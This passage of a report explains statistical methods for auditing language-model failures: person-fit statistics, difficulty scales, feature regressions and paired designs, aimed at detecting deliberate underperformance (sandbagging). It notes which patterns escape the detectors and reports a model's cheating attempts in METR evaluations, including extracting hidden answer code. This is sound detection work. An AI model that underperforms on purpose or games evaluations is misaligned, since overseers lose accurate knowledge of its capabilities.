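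If difficulty were calibrated on these models, "data" would be rated a very hard word. The human scale shows instead that the models share a failure. It is less clear whether that failure matters, because a miss means only that the model left a word off an open-ended list, and the best Qwen3 configuration listed about 13 valid words for puzzles that had 47 on average. The human solvers could also use hints.

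Tuck and Verma also report that models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard, with an average correlation of 0.46, higher than any model's correlation with people. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the figure for models compares whole puzzles while the human figure compares single words, and averaging over a puzzle removes noise. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that models' ratings of exam question difficulty agreed more with one another than with student results. Both findings suggest that models judge difficulty more like one another than like people, but neither measures how much more alike the models' failures are.

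Before these studies, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more heavily trained versions of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models improved mainly on hard tasks and still made errors on tasks people considered easy. Those models are now several generations old. On the exam questions that Li and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored between 92% and 98%, and there were very few easy questions that most models got wrong. But their measure counts only failures that most of the 21 models share, so it would miss an error that only GPT-5 makes. Shared failures on easy items had become uncommon in exams by 2025, but the word puzzles show that they still occurred elsewhere.

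Models also hold more information about human difficulty than their failures suggest. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models. These are simple formulas that, here, predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activations. On problems from a US school maths contest, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty estimated from people's results. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the best correlation with difficulty estimated from models' results was only 0.58.

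Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty. But the two sets of difficulty labels came from different problem sets, so the gap could be due to the content. They also raise the possibility that model-derived labels are noisier. The 0.88 is still relevant to the earlier scheme in which a model fakes a weaker model's failures, because the activations contain the information needed to place failures on human-hard items. However, a probe's ability to read that information does not prove that the model can use it.

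### Human working time

For long tasks, such as fixing a software project, few benchmarks have results from hundreds of people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in expert working time, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

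P = σ(s(log₂ h − log₂ t))

P is the chance of success, h the AI model's 50% horizon, t the human time for the task, and s the AI model's sensitivity to task length. The formula has the same form as the two-parameter model, with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty. However, difficulty here is based on how long people take, and the slope s varies by AI model rather than by item.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Its odds of success then double each time the task length halves. On a 15-minute task, the odds are 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of success. If the model fails that task on all eight runs, it is failing much more often than the task's length predicts.

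A model's failure on a short task may be consistent with the kind of work involved, because two tasks that take an expert 15 minutes can require very different skills. METR's November 2026 update to its measurements added more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A model can therefore fail short tasks of one kind and pass long tasks of another without hiding anything.

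The commentator Ramez Naam makes a related criticism of forecasting in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear pass or fail, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in messy real work. His criticism also applies here, because ordinary failures at real work may look surprising if the expected failure pattern comes from tidy benchmark tasks.

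The scale is also changing. When METR introduced its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026), so an auditor cannot place all the older models on the new scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

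In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating attempts. It detected them at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If an evaluator scores such runs as failures, the model may appear to fail short tasks it could have solved honestly, but if they count as successes, long tasks may appear to be within its ability. An auditor needs to separate these runs before comparing failures with task length.

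Test conditions also matter. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. An auditor who predicted its failures under that restriction from a horizon measured with written reasoning would see many failures on items that were supposed to be easy.

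### Rubrics

A rubric describes what an item requires without using anyone's success rate. Zhou and colleagues mention ADeLe, a rubric-based system that a different team published in 2025. It rates the cognitive demands of each item and builds a profile of a model's capabilities from the results.

Suppose a question needs level 1 arithmetic and level 4 chemistry, and a model's profile puts it at level 3 in arithmetic and level 2 in chemistry. A single ability score might make the model's failure look surprising, but the profile predicts it. A failure is surprising when every demand is well below the model's level in that skill.

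Because the demand ratings do not depend on any cohort's responses, a flaw shared by all models cannot raise them. The model's own profile is easier to distort because it does depend on the model's responses. If a model deliberately fails every chemistry question, its estimated chemistry level drops, and the failures then match its profile. The rubric can also omit the feature that causes the failures. "Data" would probably rate low on vocabulary and spelling, so a rubric covering only those would flag the models' misses without explaining them.

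A language model can apply the rubric, but its ratings may not match how hard students find the questions. Li and colleagues asked their 21 models to rate the difficulty of the exam questions directly, with the correct answers in view. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with student results. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.34. Difficulties fitted to the models' own answers had the same average correlation with student results, so asking for ratings was no better on average.

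The ratings were also poor predictors of the models' own errors. When a question a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the failed question as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a reason to check model-written ratings against people's ratings before using them to judge failures. It doesn't test ADeLe, though, because a general difficulty rating is cruder than a rubric with defined levels.

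### Reusing difficulties in another language

An auditor who has item difficulties for an English benchmark may want to reuse them for a translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether this works. They gave 102 models 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted each language separately and compared the estimates.

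Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. Under the Rasch model, the average correlation between two languages' difficulty rankings was 0.50 for the maths problems and 0.52 for the knowledge questions. Correlations reached about 0.35 for guessing floors but only about 0.10 for discrimination. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all the languages on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for difficulty in maths and 0.19 for discrimination. Within each language, estimates from two halves of the model pool agreed strongly, so the choice of models was not the main cause of the disagreement between languages.

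The researchers then looked for items that were easier or harder than in English after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. On average, 48% of the maths items tested and 32% of the knowledge items shifted significantly. Swahili had the highest rate for knowledge items (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest rate in maths (63%). Among items that shifted significantly, the chance of success changed by about 38 percentage points on average.

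These percentages somewhat overstate the problem for a whole benchmark. To line up the two scales, Dhar and colleagues used as a reference the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least, and tested only the rest. If all the reference items were stable, the shares of the full sets would be about 36% and 24%. Larger models may also be more consistent between languages.

An auditor who used English difficulties for a Swahili test would find many failures on supposedly easy items because of the translation. It is safer to estimate difficulty again from responses in the test language. If that is impossible, the Rasch model is better than the two-parameter model, because discriminations carry over poorly between languages.

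### Choosing a source

Other models' responses are the natural source of difficulty estimates when an auditor wants to know whether one model behaves differently from its peers. The cohort should exclude the model under test, and preferably close relatives trained on similar data, because they may share any flaw it has. The differences the auditor finds will still include ordinary strengths and weaknesses.

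To find failures that models share, the auditor needs a difficulty scale from outside the cohort of models. Human success rates are suitable if enough people took the same items under similar conditions. A precise measure of a task's complexity also works where one exists, as it does for the grammar problems. In either case, someone has to read the failed items, because many will reflect harmless differences between people and models.

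Human working time is a suitable measure of difficulty for long tasks when success rates are unavailable, provided the auditor compares tasks of the same kind and runs the model with the same tools and reasoning settings. Rubrics are more useful when the auditor suspects a weakness in one area. If the model may be failing deliberately, the auditor should estimate its level in that area from work it had no reason to do badly.

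Comparing an item's difficulty for people with its difficulty for the cohort can narrow the possible causes of a failure. If an item is easy for people but hard for the cohort, as "data" was in the word puzzles, the auditor should investigate what the models share before suspecting any one of them. If the item is easy for both people and the cohort but one model fails it on every fresh run, a shared flaw or a general difference between people and models is unlikely to be the cause, and the auditor has good reason to examine that model more closely.

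## Measuring how far a model's failures depart from the expected pattern

Once every item has a difficulty, an auditor can measure how far one model's results depart from the expected failure pattern. Take the earlier benchmark of 100 items in five bands of 20, and suppose that three models each fail 33 items:

| Failures at difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
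| Expected at θ = 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary model | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 33 |
| Shallow model | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 33 |
| Flat model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 33 |

The names describe how steeply each model's success falls as the items get harder. All three score 67, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability. The reason lies in the equation that the maximum-likelihood estimate solves, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes as

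Σ (X − P) P′ / (P(1 − P)) = 0

Σ means adding over all items, X is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and P′ is how fast P rises with θ. In the Rasch model, P′ equals P(1 − P), so the two cancel and the equation becomes ΣX = ΣP. The estimate is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual score, whichever items the AI model solved. For a score of 67, it is 1.02, which the calculations here round to 1 and treat as known. In the two-parameter model, each item's term is also multiplied by the item's discrimination, so AI models with equal scores can get different ability estimates.

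### Guttman errors

The simplest measure of misfit is the number of Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the model fails the easier one and passes the harder one. Counting them requires only the order of the items from easy to hard. In the invented table of five models and five items, Model B has no Guttman errors. Model E has five, because it fails item 1 while passing items 3, 4 and 5, and fails item 2 while passing items 4 and 5. Its failure on item 2 and pass on item 3 don't count as an error because the two items are equally difficult.

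In the five-band benchmark, the count multiplies the failures in each band by the successes in all harder bands. For the ordinary model this gives

1 × 48 + 2 × 30 + 6 × 16 + 10 × 6 = 264

An honest model with an ability of 1 makes about 253 Guttman errors on average, so a count of 264 is unremarkable. The shallow model makes 487 and the flat model 786. The largest number possible with a score of 67 is 2,120. Dividing each model's count by the maximum for its score makes models with different scores easier to compare. A related index, H_t, compares the observed number of errors with the expected number. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) explains that low values of H_t signal misfit, as do high numbers of Guttman errors.

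Counting pairs ignores how far apart the two items are in difficulty. Failing an item at b = −2 and passing one at b = 2 counts as one error, as does failing at b = 0 and passing at b = 1. For an honest model with an ability of 1, the first combination happens about 1.3% of the time and the second about 13%. The count also depends on the items having the same difficulty order for every model, which the two-parameter model doesn't guarantee.

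### Infit and outfit

Infit and outfit use the predicted probabilities as well as the order. Both start from the squared standardised residual of each response:

z² = (X − P)² / (P(1 − P))

The numerator is the squared gap between the result and the prediction, and the denominator is the variance that chance alone would produce. For a failure, z² works out as P/(1 − P), the odds of the success that didn't happen. A failure in the easiest band therefore adds about 20, while a failure at the model's own ability adds 1. Outfit is the plain average of z² over N items. Infit weights each z² by the item's variance, which is largest where the outcome is most uncertain:

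outfit = Σz² / N

infit = Σ(X − P)² / ΣP(1 − P)

Outfit and infit both have an expected value of 1. Values above 1 mean the responses are less predictable than the theory implies, and values below 1 mean they are more predictable. The ordinary model has an outfit of 1.01 and an infit of 1.02. The corresponding figures are 1.63 and 1.32 for the shallow model, and 2.44 and 1.67 for the flat model.

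Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, illustrate the difference between the two with patterns of 16 responses. In each of these the test-taker gets eight items right:

| Responses, easiest item first | Suggested diagnosis | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110110110100000 | Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0111111110000000 | Carelessness | 3.8 | 1.0 |
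| 1111111000000001 | Lucky guess | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1111000011110000 | Special knowledge | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1010101010101010 | Fixed answering habit or wrong key | 4.0 | 2.3 |

One failure on the easiest item nearly quadruples outfit and leaves infit at 1.0. Infit responds more to unexpected patterns on items near the test-taker's ability, such as the block of failures in the "special knowledge" pattern, but even there it rises only to 1.3. The carelessness and lucky-guess patterns have identical values, so neither statistic distinguishes an unexpected failure on an easy item from an unexpected success on a hard one. BgGPT's tendency to answer "Yes" would produce a pattern like the one in the last row if "Yes" and "No" items alternated when sorted by difficulty.

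Extreme values are more common for outfit than for infit because a few responses can dominate outfit. *Child development with the D-score* applied both statistics to 16,538 sets of developmental measurements. Infit exceeded 3.0, the customary limit there, in 43 sets, and outfit did in 446.

Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean*, calls values between 0.5 and 1.5 productive for measurement and values above 2.0 damaging to it. By that guide, the shallow model's infit of 1.32 is acceptable. But an honest model's infit on this benchmark has a standard deviation of only 0.12, so 1.32 is more than two and a half standard deviations above the expected value. The guide rates how much misfit harms an ability estimate, not how improbable the pattern is. *Person Fit Statistics* (2001), a note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, argues that harm to the estimate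 is what matters and that an improbable pattern need not be misleading. This is reasonable for an examination board deciding whether to report a mark, but an auditor looking for hidden causes of failure needs to know how improbable the pattern is, even if the misfit hardly affects the ability estimate.

### The person response function

The person response function gives one model's chance of success at each level of difficulty. To estimate it, an auditor sorts the items by difficulty, divides them into groups and calculates the success rate in each. For the three models, with the expected rates for comparison:

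| Success rate at difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at θ = 1 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | 95% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Shallow model | 85% | 80% | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Flat model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 65% | 60% |

*The person response function as a tool in person-fit research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001) describes how earlier psychometricians read such curves. They took a low left end as a sign of carelessness, a high right end as a sign of guessing, and the slope as a measure of how closely success follows difficulty. The flat model's curve is low on the left and high on the right. With a language model, a low left end could equally come from a gap in knowledge or deliberate failure, and a high right end could come from having seen the hard items in training.

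Sijtsma and Meijer also give a test for places where success rises with difficulty. In their example, a test-taker gets 3 of the 10 easiest items right and 8 of the next 10. If all 20 items were equally hard, any arrangement of the 11 successes would be equally likely, and the chance of 3 or fewer falling in the first group would be 3.5%. Because the first group is easier, the true chance is lower, so the test can understate the evidence but not exaggerate it.

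This reasoning requires item curves that don't cross. Under the two-parameter model they often do, so an honest model's success rate can rise with difficulty. Sijtsma and Meijer found that crossing curves barely affected their results in simulations where discriminations ranged from 0.8 to 1.2. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a much wider range of discriminations in safety benchmarks, roughly tenfold. An auditor can avoid the problem by grouping items by predicted probability of success instead of by difficulty, b, and comparing each group's success rate with its prediction.

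### The l_z statistic

The most common single number for a whole response pattern is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. It starts from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of exactly the responses observed:

l = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

Each success contributes ln P, and each failure contributes ln(1 − P). A more improbable pattern has a more negative l. But l also becomes more negative as the number of items grows, so the raw value means little until the auditor knows what an honest model would get. Replacing each X by its expected value P gives the expected log-likelihood:

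E(l) = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

The difference between what a success and a failure contribute to l is ln(P/(1 − P)), the logit of P. Squaring this and multiplying by the variance of the response gives each item's share of the variance of l:

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P/(1 − P))]²

The statistic is then the distance from expectation, in standard deviations:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

In the five-band benchmark at θ = 1, the logits are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the parts are:

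| Difficulty b | ln P | ln(1 − P) | E(l), 20 items | Var(l), 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.049 | −3.049 | −3.82 | 8.13 |
| −1 | −0.127 | −2.127 | −7.31 | 8.40 |
| 0 | −0.313 | −1.313 | −11.64 | 3.93 |
| 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −13.86 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.313 | −0.313 | −11.64 | 3.93 |
| Total | | | −48.3 | 24.4 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 24.4, or 4.94. The shallow model has 17 successes and 3 failures in the easiest band, which contribute 17 × (−0.049) + 3 × (−3.049) = −9.97. The other four bands contribute −10.54, −12.27, −13.86 and −15.27, for a total of −61.9. The same steps for all three models give:

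| Model | l | l − E(l) | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −48.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Shallow | −61.9 | −13.6 | −2.8 |
| Flat | −77.9 | −29.6 | −6.0 |

If l_z followed a standard normal curve, an honest model would score as low as the shallow model about 0.3% of the time, and as low as the flat model about once in a billion times. The normal curve is an approximation, and it needs correcting when the auditor estimates θ from the same responses.

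An isolated flag also means little when an auditor checks many models. Felt, Castaneda and colleagues (2017), in *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*, applied a version of l_z for rating scales to questionnaires from 394 patients treated for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder. Checks based on total scores found no outliers, but the person-fit statistic fell outside ±2 for 18 patients. Even if all 394 patients had fitted the model perfectly, a standard normal statistic would fall outside that range for about 18 of them. Felt and colleagues treated the cut-off as a starting point for looking at individual answers, and the count doesn't justify going further.

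### What a single number hides

Sinharay shows that infit, outfit and l_z belong to one family. Each adds up the surprises, X − P, after multiplying them by a weight. The weights explain much of what each statistic can detect. Scaled so that a failure at b = 0 counts as 1, a failure adds this much misfit for a model with an ability of 1:

| Difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
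| Infit | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| l_z | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Outfit | 8.5 | 3.1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Outfit is most sensitive to failures on very easy items, infit is least sensitive, and l_z falls in between. The negative weight at b = 2 means that a failure there makes the fit look better, because the theory predicts failure. All three weights are zero at b = 1, the model's own ability, because success and failure are equally likely there and neither adds to the misfit.

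These statistics can miss failures concentrated in one difficulty band. Suppose a fourth model fails 0, 1, 3, 20 and 9 items across the bands. It also has 33 failures and so the same estimated ability, but it fails all 20 items at b = 1 and passes 11 of the 20 harder ones. A model whose failures followed the expected pattern would have about a one-in-a-million chance of failing all 20. Yet this model's l_z of +0.5, infit of 0.97, outfit of 0.79 and 281 Guttman errors would not attract attention.

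The model's person response function shows where its failures depart from the expected pattern. From the easiest band of items to the hardest, its success rates are 100%, 95%, 85%, 0% and 55%. By Sijtsma and Meijer's local test, the chance of such a rise between the last two bands is at most about 1 in 14,000. The auditor can then read the 20 items in the fourth band, which may all concern one topic or share a format that the model handles badly.

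The curve can miss departures that l_z detects. The flat model's success rate never rises with difficulty, so the local test does not flag it. Sijtsma and Meijer suggest a separate trend test for curves that fail to decline, which would flag the flat model. The shallow model would pass both tests because its success rate declines, but too slowly. No single band of its results is very surprising either. An honest model would have at least three failures in the easiest band about 7% of the time, and at least nine successes in the hardest band about 6% of the time. The shallow model's l_z of −2.8 comes from adding up small departures in several bands.

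A simulation by Sijtsma and Meijer shows how much the size of the item groups matters. Simulated test-takers of average ability answered 40 items but had only a 25% chance of success on the five easiest. At the 5% significance level, the local test detected 30% of them with groups of five items, 5% with groups of ten and none with groups of 20. ZU3, a statistic for the whole pattern, detected 63%. The researchers recommend starting with a whole-pattern statistic when the type of misfit is unknown, then using the curve with several group sizes to locate the misfit. An auditor who already suspects a particular set of items can start with the curve.

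The same fault is easier to detect in a stronger test-taker. ZU3 detected 13% of the careless test-takers at θ = −2 and 98% at θ = 2, because the strong ones would otherwise have passed nearly all the easy items. Detection rates are probably lower in real data. Goldammer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's careless answers were considerably harder to detect than careless answers generated at random by a computer.

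Identifying the items that cause the misfit also shows whether a model failed easy items or passed hard ones, which l_z alone doesn't. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied Zh, another name for a standardised l_z, to language models on medical benchmarks, scoring each model separately on each topic. Low values were disproportionately common where ability was low. Most of the low-ability results with at least three correct answers on items that fewer than 20% of models solved fell below the misfit threshold. The unexpected responses here were correct answers to very hard questions. Lucky guesses would produce them if the fitted item response model had no guessing floor, and so would having seen the answers in training. An auditor who took every low l_z as a sign of deliberate failure on easy items would misread these results.

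### Unusually good fit

Responses can also follow difficulty too closely. Suppose a model passes all 60 items in the three easiest bands, seven at b = 1 and none at b = 2. It also has 33 failures, but no Guttman errors. Its l_z is +3.7, its infit is 0.52 and its outfit is 0.38. An honest model with an ability of 1 should fail about nine of the 60 easier items and solve about five of the hardest, so it is unlikely to pass all the easier items and fail all the hardest ones.

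Linacre and Wright explain that this kind of pattern is a problem for measurement because splitting the test by difficulty gives contradictory results. The test-taker gets everything right on the easy part, which implies infinitely high ability, and everything wrong on the hard part, which implies infinitely low ability. They ask whether such a sharp transition reflects ability at all, or something like a time limit. With language models, a limit on output length could have the same effect if harder items need longer answers. *Person Fit Statistics* mentions that scoring software can also produce the pattern by marking items the test-taker never reached as wrong.

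An auditor who flags only large negative values of l_z, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, would miss the sharp cutoff that appears when a model deliberately fails items above a chosen difficulty. Flagging large positive values as well takes no extra work, but it raises the number of false alarms unless the auditor makes each threshold stricter.

Errors in the item parameters can also produce good fit. If every item in the five-band benchmark has a discrimination of 2 but the auditor assumes 1, success falls more steeply with difficulty than predicted, and an honest model with an ability of 1 gets an average l_z of about +2.6. Linacre describes a similar effect when difficulties carried over from another group of test-takers are too close together for the new data. This may matter when auditors score language models on scales calibrated with people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated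 Responses Support Assessment Development* (2026) reports overfit, meaning unusually good fit, for model-generated responses on such scales, but does not establish why individual response patterns misfitted.

Dependence between items is another possible cause. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which checks a physics test, notes that an item with overly predictable results may not be independent of the others. Dependence can make a single model's pattern fit better or worse. The near-copies in the earlier example made a cluster of easy failures more likely, but they also raised an honest model's chance of passing all 20 of the easiest items to about 78%, from 38% if the items were independent.

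Comparing the model with its peers helps separate these explanations. If most models in the calibration cohort also have high positive values, the item parameters or dependent items are the likely cause. If only one model does, the auditor should first look for truncated answers and unanswered items scored as wrong, then examine the items on either side of the cutoff.

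## Testing whether a particular feature explains the extra failures

A general misfit statistic such as l_z can show that a model failed items it was unlikely to fail, but not what those items have in common. It can also miss a problem that affects only some of the items. An auditor who suspects a specific feature, such as a dangerous topic or wording that reveals the model is being evaluated, can test it directly.

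Suppose 20 of the 100 items in the five-band benchmark concern dangerous chemistry, four in each band. A model with an ability of 1 answers the other 80 normally, but on these 20 its odds of success drop to about a seventh of their normal value. It fails about 13 of the 20 instead of 7, and its score falls from 67 to 60. If the auditor estimates ability from all 100 items, the estimate drops to about 0.6, and this lower estimate accounts for many of the extra failures. The average l_z is then only about −0.6, which is unremarkable.

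If the auditor instead estimates ability from the 80 other items, the estimate stays at about 1. It predicts 6.7 failures on the chemistry items, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so 13.3 failures is 3.7 standard deviations above the prediction. Allowing for the uncertainty in the ability estimate reduces the gap to about 3.3 standard deviations, which is still strong evidence.

### Adding the feature to the regression

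The direct test adds one term to the two-parameter model:

logit P = a(θ − b) + γz

The marker z is 1 for items with the feature and 0 for the rest, and γ is the feature's extra effect in logits. If γ is zero, the feature adds nothing to what ability and difficulty predict. If γ is negative, the model does worse on the marked items than it should. In the chemistry example γ is −2, which has the same effect as making each marked item two units harder:

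| Difficulty b | Success without the feature | Success with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 73% |
| −1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% |

The same γ lowers accuracy by 46 percentage points in the middle band but by only 22 in the easiest and hardest bands. A reader comparing raw accuracy could therefore conclude that the feature matters more on some items than on others, even though its effect in logits is constant.

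The regression needs items both with and without the feature. If every item has the feature and all discriminations are equal, lowering γ has the same effect as lowering θ, so the data cannot separate them. General misfit statistics such as l_z have a similar problem when a model underperforms everywhere. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that l_z caught selective sandbagging but largely missed uniform sandbagging.

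If the difficulties are estimated from other models' responses, they already include any weakness those models share, so γ measures only how much worse the suspect model does than its peers.

A negative γ also leaves the cause open. The model may simply know little chemistry, or the marked items may have wrong answer keys. To check for a general weakness in chemistry, the auditor can add a second marker, w, for all chemistry items, whether dangerous or harmless:

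logit P = a(θ − b) + γz + δw

Now δ measures the weakness in chemistry as a whole, and γ measures any additional weakness on dangerous chemistry. This works only if the benchmark includes enough harmless chemistry items.

### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF), which translated items showed earlier, also occurs between groups of people, when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. The condition of equal ability is essential, because a group can do worse on an item simply by being weaker overall. A common test is a regression for each item:

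logit P = a(θ − b) + γg

Here g is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. When γ is the same at every level of ability, psychometricians call the DIF uniform.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) applied this kind of regression to students' exam results, but it compared students above and below the median ability when ability was already in the regression. For one question, the estimated group effect was 76.61 logits, which would multiply the odds of success by about 10³³ and is far too large to be real. The results probably separated the students almost perfectly, so the estimate grew almost without limit. The groups need to be based on something other than ability.

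With language models, the groups could be one developer's models and everyone else's, or models with and without a particular kind of safety training. The auditor can then test whether a dangerous item is harder for one group than for equally able models in the other. If the suspect group contains only one model, a single item gives too little evidence, so the auditor has to pool the items that share a feature, as the regression with z does.

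Matching the groups on ability requires anchor items, which work the same way for both groups. Suppose one developer's models have a γ of −2 on half the items, and the auditor estimates ability from the whole test. The models' estimated ability falls by about one logit, so the affected half looks only about one logit too hard and the unaffected half looks about one logit too easy. The auditor could then mistake legitimate results on the unaffected half for a sign that the models had already seen the answers.

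An item can show DIF without being faulty. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics items from school tests. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variance in DIF, depending on the groups compared. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor subtopics that the test designers had deliberately included. Similarly, one developer's models may do worse on virology items because their training included less virology.

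### Running the same item with and without the feature

In a stronger design, the auditor gives the model each item twice, once with the feature and once without it. The log-odds of success are a(θ − b) + γ with the feature and a(θ − b) without it. Subtracting the second from the first leaves γ. Difficulty, ability and discrimination all cancel, so the auditor doesn't need a calibration cohort.

The calculation uses only the items whose result changes. If the chance of success is p₀ without the feature and p₁ with it, then

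chance of passing only without the feature / chance of passing only with it = p₀(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₀)) = e^(−γ)

This ratio is the same for easy and hard items. Suppose a model attempts 200 pairs, passing only the version without the feature in 30 pairs and only the version with it in 10. The ratio is 3, so the estimate of γ is −1.1. If the feature had no effect, the model would be equally likely to pass either version in each of those 40 pairs, and the chance of it passing the version without the feature in at least 30 of them would be about 1 in 900.

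Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points in this example because 15% of items go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) set out the same arithmetic for prompts meant to prevent errors, where the change in the success rate equals the share of items rescued minus the share that regress. The success rate can therefore stay the same even when many individual results change.

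Pairing shows that the feature caused the difference only if the evaluator controls when the feature appears. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared responses to the same problems with and without a change of direction partway through the reasoning. Among the 80% of maths responses with the least uncertainty in their word choices, accuracy was 22.9 percentage points lower when a shift occurred. A regression with a separate baseline for each problem also linked shifts to lower accuracy. But the models produced the shifts, so a shift may cause an error, or a model may change direction because its reasoning is already going wrong.

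### An economics exam with red herrings

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) deliberately added the feature being tested, a red herring, to 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each red herring was a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but left the correct answer and the method unchanged. Akimitsu gave 38 language models each problem with and without the red herring, and with and without a request for a full explanation. Each model answered all four versions of every problem five times at temperature 0, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

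Without the red herring, the models answered 58.7% of questions correctly. Adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average and by 27.3 points for the worst-affected model. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and rose by 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the loss caused by the red herring.

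Pairing kept differences in difficulty from distorting the estimated effect of the red herring, because every problem appeared equally often in both versions. Giving each problem its own baseline in the regression raised the share of variance explained from about 10% to 38%, so the problems differed greatly in difficulty, but the estimated effect only moved from 12.4 to 12.3 percentage points. Akimitsu measured the effect in percentage points, but in logits the average accuracies correspond to a γ of about −0.5. The effect within a single problem is probably larger in magnitude, because averaging over easy and hard problems moves the estimate towards zero.

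The red herring reduced accuracy most on problems that the models considered easy. Each model had rated the difficulty of the original versions in a separate request. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the quarter rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that never solves a problem cannot do worse on it. Such cases made up 42% of the hardest quarter and 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu removed them, the relation with rated difficulty weakened by about a quarter and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The evidence for the overall loss of accuracy is much stronger.

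These failures could easily look suspicious to an auditor who did not know about the red herrings, because they affected problems the models had rated as easy and some of them recurred. With the red herring present, models with no reasoning mode tended to give slightly more consistent answers, while models that reason by default became slightly less consistent. A distracting passage caused the failures, and the experiment gave the models no incentive to fail.

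### When rewording changes the difficulty

The subtraction isolates γ only if the two versions are otherwise equally hard. If rewording an item also raises its difficulty by Δb, the difference in log-odds becomes

γ − aΔb

More data from the same model will not separate the two parts. Akimitsu did not need to separate them because the aim was to measure the total effect of the added passage. But an auditor who adds formal wording to test whether a model fails on purpose during evaluations needs to know whether that wording is harder to understand.

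Small changes in wording can matter that much. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave causal reasoning questions to 142 people and 46 language models and found that minor changes in context and framing often made both fail. Translation is a larger change. In the multilingual study by Dhar and colleagues, the average shift in an item's difficulty relative to English was 1.14 logits for the maths problems and 1.50 for the knowledge questions. A 1.14-logit increase in difficulty reduces an 88% chance of success to 70%.

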